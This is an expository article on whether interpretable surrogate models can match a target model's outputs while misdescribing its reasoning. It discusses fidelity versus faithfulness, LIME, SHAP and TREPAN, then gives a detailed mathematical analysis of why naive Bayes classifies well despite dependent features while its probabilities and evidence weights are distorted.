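# Can an interpretable surrogate be accurate yet misdescribe the reasoning it explains?

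## What is an interpretable surrogate, and what is it to misdescribe a model?

An interpretable surrogate is a simple model built to reproduce and explain the outputs of a more complicated one, called the target model. The target may be a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of dying, a program that sorts documents by topic, or a human expert whose judgments someone hopes to capture in a formula. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of a few features (items of the input, such as a patient's age), a small decision tree, or a short list of if-then rules. A person can read such a model line by line, but can't do the same with the thousands or billions of numbers inside a neural network.

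People who use surrogates this way see that the surrogate's answers nearly match the target's, and infer that the surrogate's readable reasons are also the target's. Matching answers alone are not enough to support this inference.

### Building a surrogate

Researchers build a surrogate by running the target model on a set of inputs and fitting a readable model to its outputs instead of to the true answers. An early example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik present in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, from the mid-1990s. TREPAN turns a neural network into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a class. It first replaces the labels on the training examples with the network's own classifications. Then it adds questions one at a time, always at the branch where another question could most improve agreement with the network. Ordinary tree-growing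 programs run short of examples deep in the tree. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples and having the network classify them, so that each question in Craven and Shavlik's experiments is based on at least 1,000 examples.

When TREPAN generates examples, it draws each feature's value separately, according to how common that value is in the training data. The only constraint is that the values must fit the answers already fixed along the branch, so some generated patients may combine symptoms that no real patient has together. The tree therefore copies the network's behaviour on a mixture of real and invented cases, and generating the invented cases differently could produce a different tree.

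A tree like this is a global surrogate, meant to cover every input. A local surrogate explains the output for a single input and covers only inputs close to it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used local method. To explain one classification, LIME makes variants of the input (by deleting words from a text, say, or greying out patches of an image), runs the target on each, and gives more weight to variants close to the original. It then fits a linear formula with only a few terms to the results, and the coefficients serve as the explanation.

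SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, splits a single output $f(x)$ into a sum:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the expected output before any feature's value is known, and each other $\phi_i$ is an attribution, a number for how much feature $i$ contributed. The attribution is how much the expected output changes when the value of feature $i$ becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Lundberg and Lee treat the sum as a model in its own right and show that LIME's formula has the same additive form.

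Both methods involve choices that a reader of the finished explanation rarely sees. To compute an expected output with a feature "unknown", an analyst has to fill in values for it, either drawing them without regard to the other features or drawing only values that tend to occur alongside them. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two options agree in general only when the features are independent. With LIME, the choice of which variants count as "nearby" similarly affects the result. Two careful analysts can therefore get different attributions for the same output of the same model.

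### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

In ordinary science, a simplified model represents something in the world, such as a planet's orbit or a market. A surrogate instead represents another model, as *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) notes. The process in the world, the target model and the surrogate can therefore all differ from one another.

Accuracy is how often a model's outputs agree with the true answers. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of its target, always on a stated set of inputs. Craven and Shavlik measured both on examples they had held back from training.

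| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where the reading of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

In the promoter row, the tree matches the truth more often than it matches the network it copies. That task has two classes, so whenever the tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The percentages imply that the network alone was right on roughly 9 percent of the sequences and the tree alone on roughly 6 percent. On those 6 percent, the tree gave the correct class but misdescribed what the network did.

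A surrogate can also match its model closely but match the true outcomes much less closely. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. Each fit was measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the true costs. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78, and the network scored 0.87. Eshbaugh's interpretation is that the network's advantage over a linear formula lay in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed.

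Neither number measures faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also point out that many tests of faithfulness, including the use of fidelity as evidence, rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They present this as an assumption researchers rely on in practice and leave debate about its merits for later.

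One half of that "if and only if" is much safer than the other. The claim that models with the same reasoning make the same predictions is hard to dispute for models without randomness. It means that a surrogate which often disagrees with its target cannot be reasoning as the target does, so low fidelity counts against faithfulness. The converse, that models with the same predictions have the same reasoning, would let high fidelity count in favour of faithfulness, but it is false as a general rule. For example, one program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one by one, and another can compute $n(n+1)/2$. They reach the same answer for every $n$ by quite different steps.

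Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, possibly with different degrees for different tasks or regions of the input. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so every method will eventually fail a strict test.

A faithful explanation of a bad model can easily be mistaken for an unfaithful explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94 percent of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one classification gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on religion. The explanation looked silly because the classifier had learned to rely on irrelevant words. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class.

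*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives a medical example of the same point. In the 1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. A rule-learning program found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was lower than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky for real patients because they assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern and could not see what similar patterns the networks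 contained.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to data on 14,199 of those patients. The model gives a risk score to each feature and to some pairs of features, then adds the scores. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and anyone looking at the model could see this. The asthma score is an exact explanation of the model's own output because it is the number that goes into the sum. Caruana and colleagues write that such models "accurately explain the predictions they make" while still resting on correlation. Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that a pneumonia model with this pattern suits a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment. The insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care patients actually get, whereas the doctor has to decide what care to give.

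Caruana and colleagues fitted that model to patients' outcomes, so it was not a surrogate for another model. But suppose someone had fitted a surrogate to one of the rejected neural networks and left out asthma because its sign looked wrong. Fidelity would hardly drop, because few patients in the data had asthma. The surrogate would seem more medically sound, but it would hide what a doctor most needed to know about the network, which is that it treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk.

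### Three levels of agreement

A surrogate can agree with its target to different depths:

1. In outputs: on a stated set of inputs, the two give the same answers. Fidelity measures this.
2. In response: when someone changes an input, the two outputs change in the same way, even if the change produces a case unlike any in the data.
3. In steps: the surrogate gets from input to output through the same intermediate steps as the target.

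A surrogate misdescribes its target if it agrees with the target in outputs but disagrees in response or in steps. A surrogate that disagrees in outputs is just a poor copy, which an ordinary fidelity test will detect.

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with an income above a threshold. In the lender's records, everyone in the northern district earns more than the threshold and everyone in the southern district earns less. A surrogate that approves applicants only if they live in the north then has perfect fidelity on those records. But if a northern applicant's income fell below the threshold, the model would refuse them and the surrogate would still approve them. A southern applicant who trusted the surrogate might move north to get approved, when only a higher income would change the model's decision.

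Such a failure is possible only because the records lack some combinations of district and income. If two models agreed on every possible input, they would also respond the same way to every change of input, since a changed input is another input. But nobody can check every input, because even thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations.

The DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes two checks that go further than comparing outputs. One computes attributions for both models on the same inputs and counts how many top-ranked features they share. The other compares counterfactuals, which are changed versions of an input that would get a different answer from the model. In the lending case, either check should reveal the mismatch if it includes combinations of income and district that the records lack.

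"Response" here means how the model's output changes when its input changes. Switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" in the pneumonia model lowers the predicted risk, and a faithful surrogate must reproduce that drop. The drop doesn't show how asthma affects a patient. Sarpong and Commey call confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misreading in high-stakes fields.

No amount of testing on inputs can settle whether a surrogate follows the same steps as the model. The two programs for adding up the numbers from 1 to $n$ give the same output for every $n$. To tell them apart, one has to look inside or alter an internal part and see how the output changes. Many attribution methods can't help with this. Sarpong and Commey list "implementation invariance" among the properties used to compare such methods, which requires that two models that compute the same function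 receive the same attributions. This is a reasonable requirement, but it means that the attributions carry no information about the steps.

A mismatch between the surrogate's steps and the model's matters more for some uses than for others. A loan applicant who wants to know what would change the decision only needs the surrogate to respond to changes in the input as the model does. An engineer who plans to remove part of a network based on what the surrogate shows about it needs the surrogate to follow the same steps as the model.

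### Naive Bayes as a test case

Right answers can coexist with a wrong structure in much simpler models than neural networks. Naive Bayes is the standard example. It is a classifier that scores each class $c$ by multiplying how common the class is by how common each observed feature value $x_i$ is within that class:

$$P(c \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\propto\; P(c)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid c)$$

It then picks the class with the highest score. Multiplying is valid if the features are independent within each class, meaning that once the class is known, one feature gives no further information about another. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) notes that this assumption seldom holds in practice, which is why people call it naive.

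With two classes, $c$ and $\bar c$, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(\bar c \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(\bar c)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(x_i \mid c)}{P(x_i \mid \bar c)}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the class. Each term in the sum on the right is an evidence weight, positive if the feature value favours $c$ and negative if it counts against it. Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2004), in *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, apply this to the Titanic, where 711 of 2,201 people survived. The starting log-odds of survival are log(711/1490), or about −0.74. Travelling first class adds 1.25 and being female adds 1.74. The log-odds for a woman in first class are therefore about 2.25, or a 90 percent chance of survival.

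The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues also adds up scores in log-odds, but if one added or removed a feature and refitted it, the scores of correlated features would shift. In naive Bayes they never do, because each weight comes from counting one feature at a time. Most of the Titanic's crew were men, for example, so "crew" and "male" overlap heavily, yet naive Bayes gives a crewman the full negative score for both (−0.42 and −0.57). Using Možina and colleagues' counts, it predicts a survival chance of about 14 percent for an adult man in the crew, while 24 percent of the crew actually survived.

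Whether that is a mistake depends on the measure. Zero-one loss counts only whether the predicted class is right, so the difference between 14 percent and 24 percent doesn't matter, since both lead to the prediction "died". The crew estimate does badly on calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 14 percent of the people it gives a 14 percent chance of survival will survive.

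Naive Bayes normally models data from the world, but it can also be fitted to another model's outputs and used as a surrogate. It suits this question partly because people can read it; Domingos and Pazzani cite earlier work in which doctors found its form intuitive. Its doubtful assumption is also stated in the formula, whereas a neural network's assumptions are hard even to list. Finally, the formula is simple enough to compare with the true probabilities and work out when the false assumption changes the chosen class. Domingos and Pazzani proved that it often leaves the class unchanged.

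## Why does naive Bayes classify well when its assumption is false?

Naive Bayes picks the class with the highest score, so errors in the scores don't matter unless they change which class scores highest. Domingos and Pazzani based their 1997 explanation on this. They illustrate it with an example small enough to check by hand, in which the independence assumption fails completely for one pair of features.

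### A feature counted twice

Take two equally common classes, + and −, and three yes-or-no features, A, B and C. C is independent of A within each class, but B is an exact copy of A. B adds no information, so a correct classifier would ignore it. Naive Bayes multiplies in the evidence from B as if it were new, so it counts A twice.

Let $p = P(+\mid A)$ be the probability of class + given only the observed value of A, and let $q = P(+\mid C)$ be the same for C. The correct rule chooses + when

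$$pq > (1-p)(1-q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > 1-p.$$

Naive Bayes has an extra factor for the copy, so it chooses + when

$$p^2q > (1-p)^2(1-q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

Each pair $(p, q)$ is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and each rule draws a boundary across it. Domingos and Pazzani plot the two boundaries and point out that the rules disagree only in two narrow regions between them. To find the area of these regions, write $p = \tfrac12 + t$. The correct boundary then lies at height $\tfrac12 - t$ and the naive Bayes boundary at $\tfrac12 - \frac{2t}{1+4t^2}$. The regions to the left and right of $p = \tfrac12$ have the same area, so the total is

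$$2\int_0^{1/2}\left(\frac{2t}{1+4t^2}-t\right)dt = 2\left[\tfrac14\ln(1+4t^2)-\tfrac{t^2}{2}\right]_0^{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{2}-\frac14 \approx 0.097.$$

The two rules therefore disagree on about 9.7 percent of the square and agree on the rest.

The correct rule and naive Bayes disagree, for example, when $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.2$. The correct rule compares 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for + with 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for −, and chooses −, which has a probability of 63 percent. Naive Bayes compares 0.098 for + with 0.072 for −, and chooses + with an estimated probability of 58 percent.

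A adds 0.85 to the log-odds of + and C subtracts 1.39, for a total of −0.54. Counting A twice makes the total +0.31, which changes the predicted class to +. In general, counting A twice changes the class only when A and C favour opposite classes and C's weight is larger than A's but less than twice as large. When A and C favour the same class, the extra copy only raises the predicted probability of that class.

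The 9.7 percent figure treats every combination of $p$ and $q$ as equally likely. Real data need not be spread evenly, so the figure is not an error rate. A single duplicate is also a mild case. With very many copies of A, the evidence from C would almost never matter, and the two rules would disagree on 25 percent of the square.

### The estimated winner need only be the true winner

Domingos and Pazzani then turn to any two-class problem. For an example $E$, let $r$ be the naive Bayes score for + and $s$ its score for −. Their Theorem 1 is that naive Bayes has the lowest possible error on $E$ if and only if

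$$\big(P(+\mid E)\ge\tfrac12 \text{ and } r\ge s\big)\quad\text{or}\quad\big(P(+\mid E)\le\tfrac12 \text{ and } r\le s\big).$$

The proof is short. Suppose $P(+\mid E)$ is above one half. Answering + is then wrong with probability $1-P(+\mid E)$, and answering − is wrong more often. Naive Bayes answers + when $r > s$, so in that case no classifier can do better. If $P(+\mid E)$ is below one half, the same argument holds with the signs swapped. At exactly one half, both answers are wrong equally often, so either will do. (Ties between $r$ and $s$ are a technicality, which the theorem counts in the classifier's favour.)

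Naive Bayes chooses the class with the highest score, so its scores can be inaccurate as long as the most probable class ranks first. In Domingos and Pazzani's illustration, the true probability of + is 0.51 and naive Bayes estimates 0.99. The estimate is far too high, but + is still the best prediction, so the zero-one loss is as low as it can be.

The theorem also applies to surrogates if the target model's chosen class replaces the most probable true class. A naive Bayes surrogate then has perfect fidelity on a set of inputs whenever its highest-scoring class matches the target's choice for each input, however badly it models the dependences between features. A fidelity test that compares only the chosen classes cannot detect that kind of mistake.

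In a corollary of Theorem 1, Domingos and Pazzani show that naive Bayes is optimal in exactly half the volume of the space of possible values of $(P(+\mid E), r, s)$. The classifier needs $r > s$ when $P(+\mid E)$ is above $\tfrac12$ and $r < s$ when it is below, and by symmetry these two regions fill half the space. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a classifier that always chose the opposite class from naive Bayes would also be optimal in half the volume. Domingos and Pazzani add in a note that Theorem 1 holds for any classifier that compares two estimated probabilities, so neither result is specific to naive Bayes. The half-volume figure also doesn't measure how often real examples fall in the region where naive Bayes is optimal.

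The corollary better shows how much easier it is to get the class right than the probability. Squared error penalises an estimate by the square of its distance from the true probability, so naive Bayes is optimal under it only where its estimates are exactly right. Those cases form a line through the space and so have no volume.

Guaranteeing that naive Bayes is optimal for a whole data set requires checking the condition for every example in it. Domingos and Pazzani concede that this is generally impossible because it requires the true class probabilities. Extending the guarantee to every data set a problem could produce would also take a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of features. So the theorem gives the exact condition for success but doesn't explain why real data would so often meet it.

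### Dependences that cancel

Part of the explanation is that the dependences in one class can offset those in the other. For each class $c$, define a factor for how much more common the combination of features in $E$ is than independence would imply:

$$d_c(E) = \frac{P(E\mid c)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid c)}.$$

The true odds of + against − are then

$$\frac{P(+\mid E)}{P(-\mid E)} = \frac{r}{s}\times\frac{d_+(E)}{d_-(E)}.$$

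Only the ratio of the two factors matters. Suppose fever and a fast pulse occur together twice as often as independence would imply, both among patients with an infection and among patients without one. The factor of 2 then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so naive Bayes gives the exact probability for a patient with both signs. Different pairs of features can also offset each other, as when one pair inflates the score for + about as much as another inflates the score for −. Even if the ratio isn't 1, the chosen class stays the same unless the ratio moves the odds across 1.

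In the example with the copied feature, $d_+/d_-$ equals $(1-p)/p$, which exactly corrects for the extra copy of A. This ratio equals 1 only when A is uninformative.

*An Analysis of Data Characteristics that Affect Naive Bayes Performance* (Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar, 2001) identifies another case in which strong dependence does no harm. It proves that naive Bayes is optimal if the classes are equally common and every feature is a one-to-one function of the first, so that each feature determines all the others. With $n$ features, naive Bayes then uses $P(x_1\mid c)^n$ where it should use $P(x_1\mid c)$, but raising both classes' scores to the same power doesn't change which is higher. The copied feature in the earlier example caused trouble because C had no copy, so A gained weight relative to C.

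The requirement that the classes be equally common matters for the same reason. Suppose a disease affects one person in ten and a symptom is four times as common among the ill as among the healthy. A person with the symptom has odds of 4 to 9 of being ill, or 31 percent. If the data record the symptom twice under different names, naive Bayes counts it twice but counts the rarity of the disease only once, so it gets odds of 16 to 9, or 64 percent, and predicts the wrong class.

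Rish and colleagues also simulated cases between full dependence and independence. Both naive Bayes and the best possible classifier used the true probabilities, so any gap between them came from the false assumption and not from a shortage of data. In 500 random problems with two classes and two ten-valued features, the researchers started with one feature fully determined by the other and added noise until the features were independent. Naive Bayes was optimal at both ends and did worst in between. Even there the gap was small, since all the average error rates were between about 33.6 and 34.8 percent.

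Meanwhile, the mutual information between the features, a standard measure of their dependence, fell steadily as the noise increased. It was therefore a poor guide to the damage, which first rose and then fell. For problems in which the features fully determine the class, Rish and colleagues found that the concentration of each feature's values within a class was a better guide. Naive Bayes tends to make fewer mistakes when most examples in a class share the same few values, but this guide became much less reliable as the two classes approached equal size.

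### Rules that naive Bayes can and cannot learn

For some rules, naive Bayes is guaranteed to classify correctly even though the features are dependent. Domingos and Pazzani prove this for conjunctions, which put an example in the class "yes" only if all $n$ conditions are true. With two conditions and all four combinations equally common, one combination is a "yes" and three are a "no". Within the "no" class, the conditions are dependent because if one is true, the other must be false.

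When both conditions are true, the naive Bayes score for "yes" is ¼ × 1 × 1 = ¼. The score for "no" is ¾ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/12, because each condition is true in one of the three "no" cases. Naive Bayes picks "yes" because its score is higher. If either condition is false, the score for "yes" is zero, because no "yes" example has a false condition, and naive Bayes picks "no". It therefore gets all four cases right, although it gives the "yes" case a probability of 75 percent when the true probability is 100 percent.

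The general proof follows the same steps. With all $n$ conditions true, "yes" scores $1/2^n$. The score for "no" is

$$\frac{2^n-1}{2^n}\left(\frac{2^{n-1}-1}{2^n-1}\right)^n,$$

which is smaller, because the fraction in brackets is below one half. The argument assumes that the classifier has seen every combination and that all combinations are equally common. Domingos and Pazzani show that the second condition can be loosened considerably, with trouble only when "yes" cases are rarer than $1/2^n$. They prove the matching result for disjunctions, where one true condition is enough for "yes". Rish and colleagues extended this to features with any number of values: naive Bayes is optimal whenever exactly one combination of values belongs to one class and all others belong to the other.

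Naive Bayes fails on some other rules that look just as simple. An $m$-of-$n$ rule classifies an example as positive when at least $m$ of its $n$ features are true. An equally weighted sum of the features, with the right cut-off, reproduces any such rule exactly. Naive Bayes does weight the features equally, but it can put the cut-off in the wrong place. For the rule "at least 8 of 25", Domingos and Pazzani calculate that naive Bayes also classifies examples with only 6 or 7 true features as positive.

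If all combinations are equally common, these mistakes affect only about 2 percent of cases. But nearly all combinations have at least 8 true features, so a classifier that always answered "yes" would be almost as accurate. Naive Bayes correctly rejects only about 9 percent of the "no" cases.

Adding a constant to one class's score corrects the error by moving the cut-off. In Domingos and Pazzani's preliminary experiments, a version of naive Bayes that chose this constant from the training data learned every $m$-of-$n$ rule with fewer than 18 features without error. On a real mushroom data set, the same change raised accuracy from 93.9 to 96.2 percent.

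No constant can help naive Bayes with "exclusive or", the rule that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two features is true. Each feature is equally common in both classes, so both evidence weights are zero. Domingos and Pazzani tested this rule with six irrelevant features added, and naive Bayes was right 46.1 percent of the time, no better than guessing. When they merged the two relevant features into a single four-valued feature, accuracy rose to 100 percent.

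### The 1997 experiment

Earlier researchers had noticed that naive Bayes did surprisingly well, but often on only a few data sets. Domingos and Pazzani compared it with three leading programs of the time on 28 data sets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, covering medical diagnosis, credit decisions, chess endgames and many other subjects. They split each data set at random 20 times, training on two thirds of the examples and testing on the rest. Naive Bayes had an average accuracy of 79.1 percent across the 28 data sets.

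| Rival | Method | Rival's average accuracy | Data sets where naive Bayes was more / less accurate | Same, statistically significant differences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | Decision tree | 77.2% | 19 / 9 | 12 / 8 |
| PEBLS | Comparison with stored examples | 77.6% | 16 / 11 | 12 / 6 |
| CN2 | If-then rules | 76.2% | 20 / 8 | 16 / 6 |

Naive Bayes did much better than C4.5 on some data sets and much worse on others, which the averages don't show. It scored 91.3 percent to C4.5's 78.1 on a small data set about labour negotiations, but 88.0 to C4.5's 99.2 on chess endgames. On one data set, about patients recovering from surgery, it scored 64.7 percent, while always guessing the most common class would have scored 71.2.

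Domingos and Pazzani measured the dependence between each pair of features within the classes and found a lot of it, so near-independence doesn't explain these results. In a data set about wines, for example, every feature depended noticeably on at least one other, yet naive Bayes scored 96.4 percent and C4.5 scored 92.4. Across the data sets, the average amount of dependence barely predicted how naive Bayes would do relative to the other algorithms. The $R^2$ was 0.04 for the difference from C4.5, 0.002 for CN2 and 0.0004 for PEBLS.

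This is good evidence against the idea that naive Bayes wins only where its assumption is nearly true, but weaker evidence that dependence makes no difference. The measure covers only pairs of features, so it misses dependence that appears only among three or more. It was also available for only 25 of the data sets, and with so few points, a moderate relationship could easily produce an $R^2$ close to zero.

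### Why a wrong model can beat a better one on small samples

So far the argument has mostly concerned exact probabilities. In practice, the classifier estimates them from a limited sample, and a different sample would give different estimates. Jerome Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, explains why this variation can favour a crude model.

Let $f$ be the true probability that a given input belongs to the first of two classes. Across possible training samples, a classifier's estimate of $f$ has an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The distance between $\mu$ and $f$ is the bias, which comes from the model's form, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance, which comes from differences between samples. If the goal is to estimate the probability accurately, both do harm, because the expected squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the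 variance.

Classification works differently. If the classifier chooses whichever class it estimates as more probable, then its error rate at that input is

$$\text{lowest possible error} + |2f-1|\times P(\text{estimate falls on the wrong side of } \tfrac12).$$

When $f$ is above one half and the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, the last probability is $\Phi\big((\tfrac12-\mu)/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability doesn't depend on the distance between $\mu$ and $f$. It is small when $\mu$ is on the correct side of one half by many standard deviations.

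Suppose $f$ is 0.6, so the lowest possible error rate is 40 percent. A flexible model with no bias might have estimates averaging 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. These fall below one half about 31 percent of the time, which raises the error rate to 46 percent. A crude model might have estimates averaging 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its probability estimates are typically off by slightly more (0.22 against 0.20), but it almost never picks the less likely class, so its error rate stays at 40 percent.

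Naive Bayes resembles the crude model. It counts one feature at a time, so its estimates are fairly stable even with a modest sample. Jerome Friedman argues that its bias also tends to be harmless because multiplying separate distributions smooths out the true one, pulling estimates towards the overall average. That fits the conjunction example, where naive Bayes gave 75 percent instead of 100, but not the copied feature, where double counting pushed estimates towards the extremes. In both cases the estimate often stays on the correct side of one half, which is all his formula requires.

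When the average estimate falls on the wrong side, stability increases the error, because the classifier makes the same mistake with nearly every sample. Pulling estimates towards the overall average can cause this problem when one class is much more common. Jerome Friedman demonstrated this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies each case by the classes of the most similar training examples. With 20 features and 12,800 training examples, its error was 1.3 percent when the classes were equally common and 10.5 percent when one was three times as common as the other. Shifting the cut-off reduced the higher error to 1.6 percent. Friedman recommends considering the same adjustment for naive Bayes, and it is essentially the repair that worked for $m$-of-$n$ rules. His derivation covers only two classes, which he regards as its most serious limitation.

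Domingos and Pazzani tested the idea on artificial problems whose correct answers were sets of if-then rules. Given enough examples, a version of C4.5 that produces such rules would reach 100 percent accuracy. Naive Bayes would still have an error of about 30 to 35 percent with any number of examples. But naive Bayes was more accurate on samples of up to about 1,000 examples, and its advantage extended to larger samples when there were more features.

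This result is awkward for anyone who chooses between explanations by their accuracy. A comparison on a few hundred examples would have favoured naive Bayes, even though only C4.5 could express the correct rules.

### Does correcting the assumption help?

Correcting the false assumption where it is most false can make naive Bayes less accurate, as Domingos and Pazzani showed with a constructed example. If the assumption were the main source of error, that correction should help most. Their rule has six features and assigns "yes" when at least two of $A_1$, $A_5$ and $A_6$ are true and at least two of $A_2$, $A_3$ and $A_4$ are true. In their data, $A_1$ and $A_2$ were the most strongly dependent pair.

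Plain naive Bayes was 92.8 percent accurate. Merging $A_1$ and $A_2$ into one feature, which removes the worst violation of independence, lowered accuracy to 90.1 percent. Merging $A_5$ and $A_6$ instead, the least dependent pair, raised it to 96.9 percent. Those two features interact in the same half of the rule, and merging them lets the classifier represent the interaction. The limited form of naive Bayes was a bigger problem here than the dependence in the data.

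A more ambitious correction is to learn all the dependences from the data. Nir Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt tried this in *Bayesian Network Classifiers* (1997), using Bayesian networks, diagrams with arrows between variables that depend directly on each other. Naive Bayes is the special case with arrows only from the class to each feature. On 25 data sets, networks free to take any shape were significantly more accurate than naive Bayes on six and significantly less accurate on another six.

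They traced the failures to the score that guided the search for a good network. The score rewards a network for describing all the variables well, and its measure of fit to the data is a sum over training examples of two parts:

$$\log P(\text{class}\mid\text{features}) + \log P(\text{features}).$$

Only the first part matters for classification. With many features, the second part is far larger, so the search can find a network that describes the features well but the class badly. The free networks did poorly only on data sets with more than 15 features. On the two with the worst results, which had 35 and 36 features, the networks used only five to predict the class.

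Nir Friedman and colleagues then tried a more modest change, tree-augmented naive Bayes (TAN). It keeps the arrows from the class to every feature and lets each feature depend on at most one other feature, choosing the links that capture the most dependence within the classes. TAN was more accurate than naive Bayes overall and compared well with C4.5. They conclude that modelling dependences more accurately does improve classification, a more hopeful view than Domingos and Pazzani's.

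The two findings are compatible. TAN links the features into a tree, so it doesn't have to identify the one pair whose correction matters most. It also needed an adjustment for small samples, because each extra link splits the data into smaller groups. On a data set of 148 lymph-node cases, basic TAN scored 66.9 percent, compared with 79.7 for naive Bayes. After Nir Friedman and colleagues moved TAN's small-group estimates towards the overall frequencies, it scored 85.0 percent. The same adjustment raised naive Bayes to 81.7.

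Webb, Boughton and Wang (2004) single out two later variants of naive Bayes that loosen the independence assumption and are remarkably accurate. One of them, Lazy Bayesian Rules, had matched the accuracy of boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees and were much harder to beat than C4.5 alone.

### Comparison with current methods

The programs that naive Bayes beat in 1997 are no longer the standard for data in tables. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024) compares methods on 300 data sets and places CatBoost and LightGBM, modern versions of boosted trees, in the top ranks. Logistic regression typically ranks in the middle. It is a useful comparison because, like naive Bayes, it adds up one weight per feature value in log-odds, but it fits all the weights together, so the weight is divided between two overlapping features.

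Newer methods have overtaken boosted trees. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on many prediction problems, so it can make predictions for a new table of examples without further training. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) compares it with 26 other methods on 261 small and medium-sized data sets. TabPFN v2 gave the best result on 25 percent of them, compared with 9 percent for the boosted-tree method CatBoost. On 18 large data sets, CatBoost was still well ahead, and logistic regression had the worst average rank of the five methods compared. *TabPFN-3* (2026) later reports better results than boosted trees tuned for eight hours, on a benchmark of data sets with up to a million training rows.

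Naive Bayes probably ranks no higher than logistic regression on most large tables, since it has the same additive form but cannot adjust its weights for overlap between features. Domingos and Pazzani anticipated this kind of reversal, expecting naive Bayes to run out of capacity sooner than more flexible classifiers as samples grew.

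## Can naive Bayes's probabilities and reasons be trusted?

Naive Bayes often picks the right class even when its scores are wrong, because the class depends only on the order of the scores. But a doctor may also want to know how probable a disease is and which findings point to it. Naive Bayes gives a probability for the disease and an evidence weight for each finding. The false independence assumption can make both wrong even when the chosen class is correct.

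### Counting the same evidence twice

In the earlier example, feature B is a copy of A, and C is independent of A within each class. The classes + and − are equally common, and A and C each give + a probability of 80 percent on their own.

A probability of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, and the odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply. The true odds for a case with all three features are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Naive Bayes also multiplies by 4 for B and gets 64 to 1, or 98.5 percent. The class is right and the probability is only about four points too high, but the implied risk of error drops from 1 in 17 to 1 in 65.

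The reasons are further off than the probabilities. Each feature has an evidence weight of log 4, or about 1.39, so naive Bayes attributes two thirds of the evidence for + to A and its copy, B, when their true share is half. B's weight is correct on its own, since someone who knew only B should give + a probability of 80 percent, but naive Bayes is wrong to add it to A's.

More copies of a feature make the probability much less accurate. Suppose a feature makes + 60 percent probable, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the data contain ten identical columns of it. Naive Bayes computes odds of $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ to 1, or a probability of about 98 percent, although the true probability is still 60 percent.

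An article that contains one word on a topic usually contains several more, so many of its words repeat nearly the same evidence. Bennett (2000), in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates*, gives evidence that the probabilities approach zero or one exponentially as documents get longer. If each word adds $w$ to the log-odds on average, $n$ words add $nw$, and the distance from certainty shrinks roughly as $e^{-nw}$. With $w = 0.05$ and equally common classes, 100 words give 99.3 percent and 200 words give 99.995 percent, even if the second hundred only repeat the evidence in the first. Bennett tried a family of formulas that slow this approach to certainty, with parameters fitted to the data.

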